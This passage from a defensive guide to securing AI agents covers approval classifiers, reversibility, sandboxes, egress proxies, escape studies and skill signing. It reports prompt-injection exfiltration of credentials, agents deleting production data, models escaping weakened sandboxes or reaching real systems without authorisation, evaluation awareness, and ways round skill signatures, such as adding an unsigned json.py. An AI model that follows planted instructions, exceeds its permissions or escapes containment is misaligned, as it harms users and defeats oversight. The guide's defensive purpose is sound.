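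The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive tool results either, since those may contain planted instructions.

The process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the missed cases, the model usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A bound approval specifies the action, so the model doesn't have to guess what the user agreed to.

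In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Neither a reviewing model, such as this classifier, nor a tired human reviewer changes the permissions the agent can reach.

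Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review a few important changes more carefully than a long series of routine prompts. There is some evidence that they do, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But some of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns.

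### How many harmful actions get through

The expected number of harmful actions that get past review each day is

N × h × (1 − c)

where N is the number of requests, h is the share that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a day and 0.5% are harmful, which is one a day. Those two numbers are invented. The catch rates below use Anthropic's results, assuming that a person catches 17% of harmful requests in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

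| Illustrative arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmful actions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 200 | 8% | 27.6 |
| A person reviews the riskiest 20, which include 90% of the harmful ones | 15.3% | 25.4 |
| A classifier with the 17% miss rate reviews all 200 | 83% | 5.1 |
| A classifier with the 89% catch rate reviews all 200 | 89% | 3.3 |

The person who sees 20 requests catches almost twice as many harmful ones as the person who sees 200, even though a tenth of the harmful requests never reach them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that, beyond some point, sending more requests to a person makes the system less safe, though this was not tested on people. In the first example, sending the reviewer fewer requests prevents only about two harmful actions a month, so reviewers also need more useful information about each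 request.

### Showing the change, and asking a second person

The text of a command often shows little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the build can read the user's private key and change the user's settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build command.

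The file system YoloFS stages an agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until the user reviews and accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them because they were only staged. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Staging can't reverse the theft of a key, so YoloFS also asks the user before a program reads sensitive files.

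Reviewers usually see changes to configuration files and database layouts as a diff, which marks the lines that would be added, removed or altered. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without scrutiny. This doesn't prove that diffs make people more careful, because careful developers may be more likely to inspect them. A diff is also little help with a restart, which changes no text. To judge a restart, Dana would need to see how many purchases are in progress.

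For the most dangerous changes, such as dropping a column from the orders table, the shop can require two approvers. Amazon made this kind of peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of harmful requests, two together would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Real pairs would probably catch fewer, because both see the same misleading prompt and each may count on the other to read it.

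A second approver gives stronger protection against a stolen account. The deployment system must check that two different people approved the same fingerprint and that neither approval came from the agent. If the agent impersonates Dana with Dana's own credential, it may be able to supply Dana's approval itself.

### What makes an action reversible

Since reviewers will miss some harmful actions, the shop needs a way to repair the damage. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases ended in permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report disasters, so the share of permanent losses among all mistakes is probably lower.

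Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the command. If the system delays deletion, as Railway does for 48 hours, the data can be recovered during the delay, provided the agent can't skip or shorten it.

Backups need a similar separation. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that the agent's token could not reach. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI-generated incident summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The online shop could keep its backups in a separate cloud account where the repair agent has no permissions. The program that writes the backups could be allowed to add copies but not erase them, so taking over that program would not be enough to destroy the backups.

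Applying a change to one server first limits how much there is to undo. For example, the deployment system can roll back one of 20 checkout servers, compare its errors with the others for a few minutes, then continue or stop. If traffic is spread evenly, a bad rollback affects about 5% of customers. This works poorly for database changes because all 20 servers share the database.

The table sorts ten actions that the repair agent might take, from the easiest to undo to the impossible.

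| Action | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout error count | Nothing to undo | Nothing |
| Add two checkout servers | Remove them | A small bill |
| Change a timeout setting | Restore the old setting | Any errors in the meantime |
| Roll back a release that uses the same database layout | Deploy the newer release again | Any errors in the meantime |
| Restart the checkout service | It comes back by itself | Interrupted purchases |
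| Delete a storage volume that has a 48-hour delay | Cancel the deletion in time | An outage |
| Drop a column from the orders table | Restore it from a backup | Newer entries to rebuild by hand |
| Delete the only copy of old logs | Impossible | Permanent loss |
| Send a payment to the wrong account | Ask for the money back | A loss if the recipient refuses |
| Post customers' details on a public page | Impossible, because others may have copied them | Permanent disclosure |

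Changing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but any data someone has already read with it remains exposed. Restoring a backup can't undo that exposure or reverse a payment that has been sent.

The shop can use this order to decide which actions need its engineers' attention. The agent can add servers or restart checkout without approval, within a limit on how often. Deleting a volume or a column needs approval. The last three actions aren't part of the agent's job, so the shop should remove its permissions for them, which is safer than relying on someone to refuse.

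### The television edit of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show that Mastiff was producing for the broadcaster TV4. Örn (2026) summarises the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*: according to unnamed sources, the producers gave an agent access to the server that held the edited material, and it erased hundreds of days of work beyond recovery. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

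Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. The broadcaster's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the problem was a failed backup. TV4's finding carries more weight than the anonymous claim because it comes from a named company that investigated, but it is not independent. The case is therefore poor evidence about what agents do.

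The incident is better evidence about recovery, because the backup failed regardless of who deleted the files. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, but the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027. A trial restoration might have revealed the backup's fault while the finished edit still existed.

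The online shop can run such a trial every month by restoring its newest backup into staging and checking that the latest orders are there. The trial also measures how old the restored data is and how long the restoration takes.

### Stopping an agent and what it has started

Speed matters when an agent goes wrong because it may act again based on its first mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that these follow-up actions can make the situation worse. Closing the agent's program, the obvious response, often leaves a lot running.

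Suppose an engineer sees at 2:52 that the repair agent is obeying a planted log line, and closes its program.

| What continues | Why | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The next alert starts it again | Disabling the trigger |
| A token issued at 2:50 for ten minutes | Many services check only its signature and expiry time, so a copy works until 3:00 | Expiry, or a service that asks whether the token is still valid |
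| A cached permission | The gateway stored an earlier "allow" and reuses it | Clearing the cache |
| A sub-agent | It runs on another machine with its own token | Stopping it and revoking every token derived from the first |
| A deletion queued for 4:00 | The scheduler runs it under its own account | Cancelling the job |
| A new access key | It works without the agent | Finding and deleting the key |

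Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent keeps its access after revocation, but they don't affect a queued job that runs under another account. Even delayed deletion can cause harm after the agent is stopped. If the agent had already scheduled a storage volume for deletion in 48 hours, the volume will still be deleted unless someone cancels the deletion.

Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto Mode flagged the commands before they ran. Its default rules also block agents from installing access keys or scheduled jobs, which can outlast a session.

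A more thorough remedy is to check the agent's authority again just before each effect occurs, as Santos-Grueiro proposes. The scheduler would store a reference to the permission under which the agent queued the deletion, and at 4:00 it would check whether that permission was still in force. If sub-agents' tokens and queued jobs all referred to the same permission, the engineer could disable them together by withdrawing it. But every service involved would have to make this check, and a supplier's system may not. The shop would also need its authorisation server to be available, even during the outages that the repair agent is there to fix.

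Stopping an agent abruptly can do damage. If the engineer cuts it off when ten of the 20 checkout servers have rolled back, the servers will be running two versions of the software at once. It is better to refuse new actions and let the deployment system finish or reverse the rollback. But if the agent is sending customers' details to a stranger, the engineer should cut the connection immediately and deal with the half-finished rollback later.

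## Isolating the agent's workload

Isolation limits what a running program can touch, including which files it can open, which other programs it can interfere with and which network addresses it can reach. A sandbox is an execution environment that enforces these limits. Access control limits what another system will do in response to the program's requests, as when the cloud provider checks the repair agent's credential.

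### A sealed machine with an administrator's token

Suppose the online shop runs the repair agent on a machine whose programs cannot escape or read files elsewhere. The machine's only open connection is to the cloud provider's API, and the agent holds an administrator's token. The agent can still delete every server and database the shop owns, because the provider carries out the deletions outside the isolated machine.

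If an agent has no credential but runs on an engineer's laptop without a sandbox, the provider refuses all its requests until the agent finds a token in one of the engineer's files, as the PocketOS agent did.

The part of the agent's reachable authority that lies in remote systems is roughly

R_remote = ⋃ P(s, c), over every s in S and every c in C

where S is the set of services the agent's code can connect to, C is the set of credentials it can get hold of (including none at all), and P(s, c) is everything that service s permits to someone who presents c. Isolation makes S and C smaller, and access control makes P(s, c) smaller. On the sealed machine, S has one member and C has almost nothing in it, but P covers everything the shop owns.

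### What each layer shares with the host

A sandbox runs on a host computer, whose kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out the system calls that programs make. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that kernel the agent's code can use. This matters because a bug in any part the code can use may let it escape the sandbox.

The lightest form of isolation restricts an ordinary process. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process can open, and seccomp filters its system calls. Claude Code takes this approach, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace but denies network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

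A container gives a process its own view of the computer, with separate files, network connections and a separate list of processes, but the process still uses the host's kernel.

gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. The agent's system calls go to gVisor, which handles most of them itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude writes and runs in the chat product claude.ai.

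A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker starts very small virtual machines, and Kata Containers lets operators manage such machines like containers. As Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* explains, the sandboxed program then shares no kernel with the host. A program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to break the hypervisor, the software that provides the simulated hardware, to reach the host.

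| Layer | What the agent's code shares with the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Very little delay, but someone has to write exact rules |
| Container | The kernel | Time to start the container |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, used through gVisor | Slower system calls, and some software won't run |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the physical hardware | Memory for another kernel, start-up time, and hardware support for virtualisation |

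The choice of sandbox can depend on hardware support. Coproduct's *Agent Sandbox Integration* recommends gVisor for trying out a setup on a laptop, which may lack that support, and Firecracker for production.

Start-up time matters more for agents than for most software. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) argues that each tool call needs a fresh sandbox, which makes creating sandboxes the bottleneck. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across many servers, in units called pods. A new pod adds a delay of about a second (Kubernetes, 2026). If the repair agent made 30 tool calls during an incident, creating a pod for each would add about half a minute to the outage. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of sandboxes running and hand one over on request.

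Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, asked why their security software couldn't see inside it. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and the boundary that contains the agent also blocks monitoring software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

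### Folders and network addresses

An agent usually needs some of the host's files, so the operator makes a folder visible inside the sandbox by mounting it. Cowork offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Blocking deletion helps, but an agent that can write to a file can presumably still erase its contents. The repair agent needs only a read-only copy of the logs and an empty folder for its own scripts.

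Mounted folders can contain symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files elsewhere. The sandbox has to follow each link before checking the path, or a link in a permitted folder can expose files outside it. Folders can also contain settings that a program acts on as soon as it starts. Three flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code read those settings only after the user agrees.

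Most sandboxes control outgoing traffic with an allowlist of permitted addresses. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for planted text would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

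A correct allowlist can still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work, so the API's address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher then reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and the attacker's key for the API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy, which relays and checks outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because the address was permitted. In the formula's terms, S was as small as the product allowed, but the attacker had added a credential to C.

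The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic now treats adding an address to an allowlist as granting access to every function available there. It also observes that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. Older components have been attacked and repaired for many more years, which is a good reason to write as little of a sandbox as possible from scratch.

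Name lookups need separate treatment. Before a program connects to a named site, it normally gets the site's numerical address from a name server. This lookup can leak data, because the program chooses the name and whoever runs that domain's name server sees it. A permitted name can also lead to an address inside the company's own network. A sandbox can handle both problems by having the proxy check each name against the allowlist, look it up only if it is permitted, and reject any internal address that nobody has approved.

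A program on a cloud server can request temporary credentials for the server's role from a metadata service at a fixed local address, 169.254.169.254. This saves engineers from storing keys in files, but in its simplest form the service responds to any program on the machine. An agent that starts with no credentials may therefore be able to obtain the server's, unless the sandbox blocks access to the service.

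### One connection through OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, combines most of these controls. Suppose a script in the repair agent's sandbox calls the cloud provider. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell handles the connection:

1. The script opens a connection. The sandbox has its own network, and the only exit is a proxy, so the script can't go around it.
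2. The proxy identifies the program that opened the connection. If someone has replaced that program since its first use, the proxy refuses.
3. The proxy compares the address, port and program with the policy. If no entry matches, it blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator, who can add the address.
4. The proxy looks up the name and rejects internal addresses that the policy doesn't declare. It always blocks the metadata service's address.
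5. The proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can insert a credential that the agent never sees. It can also compare each request with more detailed rules.

Inspecting the decrypted traffic might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query format that puts the operation's name in the request body, where OpenShell can read it. A policy that allowed only the operations needed for deployment would have blocked `volumeDelete` before the request left the sandbox.

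OpenShell uses Landlock to restrict the agent's file access and seccomp to restrict its system calls. It fixes these limits when it creates the sandbox, so changing them requires a new sandbox. Operators can change the network rules while the agent runs, but an approved address stays approved until someone destroys the sandbox.

Part of this protection is off by default. A policy entry by default covers only the address, port and program, and the proxy doesn't examine what the agent sends. If the customer adds rules for individual requests, the default mode is `audit`, in which the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request.

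The file limits are also "best effort" by default. On a kernel without Landlock, the sandbox runs without them and raises a high-severity warning. NVIDIA relies on those limits to stop an agent from reading local keys, so an old kernel could leave the keys exposed. The documentation describes these defaults and recommends switching to `enforce` once the customer has tested the rules, and to `hard_requirement` wherever a gap in file isolation is unacceptable. Until someone changes the settings, a correct policy may only produce log entries.

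### Separating customers and incidents

A tenant is a customer or team that shares infrastructure with others. In Kubernetes, a namespace groups one tenant's resources, a network policy limits which pods can exchange traffic, and a quota stops one tenant from using all the memory. Red Hat combines all three for companies that run many agents, and calls for hostile testing to confirm that the boundaries hold. Pods in separate namespaces can still run on the same server and share its kernel, so Red Hat also offers Kata virtual machines for individual agent sessions.

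A Kubernetes project called Agent Sandbox gives each agent a sandbox with a stable network name, suspends it when idle and resumes it where it left off. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata, which the operator selects in the configuration. If the operator doesn't select one, what the project calls a sandbox will normally be an ordinary container.

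Resuming where the agent left off can also preserve an attack. If a planted log line gets the repair agent to save a misleading note on Monday, the note is still there for Tuesday's incident. Anthropic warns of the same risk in any memory or working folder that outlasts a session. Claude.ai avoids it by giving each session a temporary file system. The shop could start every incident in a clean sandbox and let an engineer decide which notes to keep. The shop would then lose some of the agent's knowledge of recurring faults, and engineers would have more to read.

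### Three compartments for the repair agent

The repair agent can't work in a sealed sandbox, as a program that analyses a spreadsheet can, because restarting a service means changing something outside the sandbox. Steinder and Franke trace the difficulty to an assumption in older platforms that a program acts only on its own memory or on resources the platform controls. An agent sends emails, moves money and deletes records in systems that belong to others, and no operating system sorts such operations by whether they are reversible.

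The shop can still isolate most of the agent's work by dividing it into compartments.

| Compartment | What it contains | What it can connect to | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The program that calls the model, and its text | The model, the code compartment and the gateway | Any request that the gateway's policy allows |
| Code execution | Scripts and a read-only copy of the logs | Nothing outside | The logs, and the chance to return false results |
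| Credentials | The tool gateway and its keys | The deployment system | Everything the keys permit |

During the checkout outage, the agent might write a script that counts errors before and after each release. The script runs in the code compartment, where scripts that come with a skill can also run, and returns a short table of counts. A faulty script can damage only its own working folder. The model then requests a rollback, and the gateway checks the request and supplies the credential. The credential compartment is the most valuable target, so it should run no model and no code that the agent has written.

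Where to put the planning program is less obvious. The first version of Cowork ran everything inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could grant an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved planning outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. User credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets only a narrower session token, which the company can revoke separately.

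Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. This is true only if the planner can't run commands on the host. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted prompt or a tired user's click can make that process run something unconfined. The repair agent's planner should therefore have no shell and be able only to send scripts to the code compartment and requests to the gateway.

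Compartments, like sub-agents, still pass text to one another, so an instruction that an attacker plants in a log can reach the model through a script's output. In one prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

### How often models leave a weakened sandbox

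O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, put Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes to see what they would do. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the set-up. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario contains a routine operations task and, outside the sandbox, a file, credential or simulated internet service that would help the model finish it. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the whole test.

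The most recent models, the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios. They used something there without reasonable authorisation in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also gives the figures for the newest models and Mythos 5.

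*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a related result two weeks before Anthropic published Siren. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. These rates are probably higher than Siren's because they count all use of outside resources, even use that a reasonable person might excuse. Both sets of figures show the same steep fall between model generations. Anthropic isn't sure of the cause, though its researchers suspect that training on boundaries contributed.

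Models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked a permission. With these instructions, the newest models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Researchers also added two other measures, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and Auto Mode's check on each command. With all three measures, 杨 reports, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

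These measures take little effort, and it is well worth describing the sandbox to the agent. But the holes remained, so the models could still get the same access as before.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then accessed production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted a review at Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

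Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The incidents show how dangerous it is to assume that a barrier exists, but they are poor evidence about how strong sandboxes are, because the barrier Anthropic was relying on was not there. The false description may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

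AISI deliberately enabled internet access in its July hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and AISI no longer enables access by default. OpenAI's case is better evidence of a barrier failing, as is a smaller incident that Anthropic disclosed about Mythos 5.1. During an outside partner's test, that model exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

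Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests after the July incidents. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* summarises the changes: hardened sandboxes without internet access, explicit statements of scope, a check for escape routes before each run, and monitoring that can block an action, end the run and alert a person.

The check before each run is easy to copy. Before the repair agent starts, a small program in its sandbox can try to reach an outside website, the metadata service and a file that should be hidden. If any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. This check would have caught the configuration error behind Anthropic's four cases, but not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's.

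### What the figures imply for a sound sandbox

Let q be the chance that a sandbox has a hole that the agent finds, and m the chance that the agent then misuses what lies beyond it. The chance of misuse in any one task is

q × m

Siren supplies the hole, so it mostly measures m, and in scenarios designed to tempt the agent. It gives little information about q for a properly configured sandbox. For example, if m is 1%, which is within the range for the newest models, and q is one in a thousand, the agent misuses outside resources in about one task in 100,000. If a configuration error leaves a hole open from one task to the next, q is close to 1, and the same agent misuses them in about one task in 100.

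The owner has more control over q than over m. According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates are not real-world rates and that the measures it tested can't replace correct configuration and patching. But q also depends on the model. A better model may find holes that its predecessor missed, so a sandbox that contained an older agent needs retesting with a newer one.

The value of m is also uncertain, because models often suspect that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Those audits are separate from Siren. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would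 in production, or it may treat everything within reach as part of the test.

The shop can reduce the damage from an escape without settling that question. It can run the code compartment on a server that stores no credentials, has no cloud role and serves no other team. An agent that escaped its sandbox would then find very little there to misuse.

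## Signed skills: what a signature proves

The repair agent's code compartment runs scripts that come with skills, and its planning program reads the skills' instructions. Anyone who can alter those files can influence how the agent uses its permissions, even if the sandbox has no flaws. The shop can detect such changes by checking a signature, which is a cryptographic value. People often assume a signature proves much more than it does, which is that the holder of a given key approved those exact bytes.

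### What is in a skill folder

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all use skills in one open format. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a file named `SKILL.md` and suggests three subfolders. The shop's rollback skill could look like this:

| Part | In the rollback skill | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `SKILL.md` | The skill's name, a description and the steps of a rollback | Reads the name and description at startup, and the rest when a task calls for the skill |
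| `scripts/` | `check_layout.py`, which checks whether a release changed the database layout | Runs it |
| `references/` | `contacts.md`, a list of engineers to call | Reads it when the steps mention it |
| `assets/` | Nothing here, but often templates | Copies them or fills them in |

The instructions need as much protection as the scripts because the agent acts on both. Suppose a sentence in `SKILL.md` requires the agent to stop and call an engineer if the release changed the database layout, and someone edits it so that the agent continues and informs an engineer afterwards. A malware scanner would find nothing because the edit contains no code. The agent might then use its legitimate rollback permission in the one case where the shop wanted it to stop.

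`SKILL.md` can also have an `allowed-tools` line, which lists tools the agent may use without asking. This field is experimental in Agent Skills, and not every agent supports it. In an agent that does, editing one line of text can remove an approval step.

### From files to a signature

Signing a folder relies on hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. Changing a single letter gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The process has six steps:

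1. The publisher computes the hash of every file in the folder.
2. The publisher lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which nobody else should have.
4. The shop downloads the folder and the signature, which comes with the manifest.
5. The shop's verifier, a program that checks signatures, uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature matches the manifest.
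6. The verifier hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

If M is the set of path-and-hash pairs in the signed manifest and D is the set computed from the files on disk, the last step checks that

D = M

The table shows the result for the rollback skill after someone has changed the sentence about calling an engineer. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Match |
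|---|---|---|---|
| `SKILL.md` | 7c1e… | b40a… | No |
| `scripts/check_layout.py` | 19fd… | 19fd… | Yes |
| `references/contacts.md` | e263… | e263… | Yes |

The verifier rejects the folder if it finds even one mismatch. The attacker could put the new hash, b40a…, into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the verifier has to accept only signatures made with the publisher's key.

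CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature for the whole collection of files instead of one per file. With separate signatures, someone could combine this month's `SKILL.md` with last year's script, and every file would still pass verification.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of skills for its own products, which held 110 skills for 24 products in June 2026. It signs them in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format for AI models. It also suits skill folders because a skill folder, like a model, consists of many files that belong together. The signature is detached, meaning that it is in a separate file and doesn't change the signed files.

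In NVIDIA's catalogue, the signature file is `skill.oms.sig`, at the top of each skill's folder. It contains the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them. NVIDIA says the program that fills the catalogue leaves out any skill without this file.

The user also needs a trust root, a key or certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. NVIDIA's is the certificate file `nv-agent-root-cert.pem`. The verifier checks that the signer's certificate leads back to this root, then checks the signature and the files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends running these checks on the final installed folder, because checking the download would miss anything that changed during installation.

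NVIDIA keeps the certificate in the same online repository as the skills. An attacker who gained control of the repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together, and the replacement would pass a first-time user's check. The shop can avoid this by saving the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel, and using the saved copy for every later check, which an attacker's replacement would fail.

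The verifier can also have bugs. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, an early version of the command-line tool could report success and return a success code after a failed verification. A deployment program that relied on this code would have installed the altered skill. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. The shop could guard against similar bugs by regularly running the verifier on an altered skill and checking that it reports a failure.

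NVIDIA says it is "publicly experimenting" with signatures for skills. The verifier, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), was still labeled "Alpha" at release, although its developers promise a stable programming interface.

### Strict and lenient checking

NVIDIA's documentation and its announcement give different commands for verifying a skill. The documentation's standard command fails if the folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest. NVIDIA prefers this command for production unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files. Both sample commands in the announcement include the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, and they still did in November 2026. The catalogue's instructions used the same option in June.

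With that option, the verifier checks only that

M ⊆ D

Every signed file must still be present and unaltered, but the folder may also contain other files. An added file can be enough for an attack. When Python runs a script, it looks for imported modules in the script's own folder first. If `check_layout.py` imports the standard module `json`, an attacker can add a file called `json.py` beside it. Without any change to the signed files, Python then runs the attacker's file instead of the standard module. An added text file is less dangerous, but could still mislead an agent whose instructions tell it to read everything in `references/`.

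NVIDIA doesn't explain the option in its announcement. It is probably there for convenience, because programs often leave files in the folders they use. Python, for example, may store compiled copies of modules in a subfolder named `__pycache__`. The shop can keep the strict check by making the installed folder read-only and having scripts write elsewhere.

Even a strict check skips some files. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* shows that the verifier by default ignores four paths used by git and GitHub, including the `.git/` folder. This gap is fairly small, because a signed file would normally have to direct the agent to those paths. *Signing and verification*, the documentation for another skill-signing tool, haiku.skills, lists more exclusions, including `__pycache__` and `node_modules`. Those folders can contain code that a skill's scripts run, so an attacker could change the skill's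 behaviour and the signature would still verify. The shop should check which files its tool leaves out before relying on a signature to cover "every file".

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher who signs with a long-lived private key must keep it secret for years. A thief who copies it can sign anything in the publisher's name, and the theft may go unnoticed until a forged skill turns up.

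Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keeping such a key. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how it signs an agent card, a document with which an agent introduces itself to other agents. The same steps would work for a skill:

1. An automated workflow on GitHub, which hosts the publisher's source files, proves its identity with a token from GitHub.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
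3. The workflow signs the card.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log to which entries can only be added.
5. The workflow discards the private key.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that people can still verify the signature years later because the log contains proof of the signing. If a rogue employee signs a skill in the company's name, the log also records that, but someone has to check the log to notice. Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this automatically.

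Sigstore also changes what the shop has to trust. NVIDIA's users trust a root certificate, whereas IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was a particular IBM email account. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name, so verification proves very little unless it checks for a specific identity. Sigstore removes the risk of a stolen key file, but it makes the publisher's accounts more important to protect, because an attacker who takes over the right account or workflow can still sign a malicious skill.

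### What build provenance adds

Suppose an engineer at the publisher edits `SKILL.md` on a laptop and signs the folder with the company's key without showing anyone the change. The signature is genuine, but it doesn't record that the edit bypassed the company's usual process.

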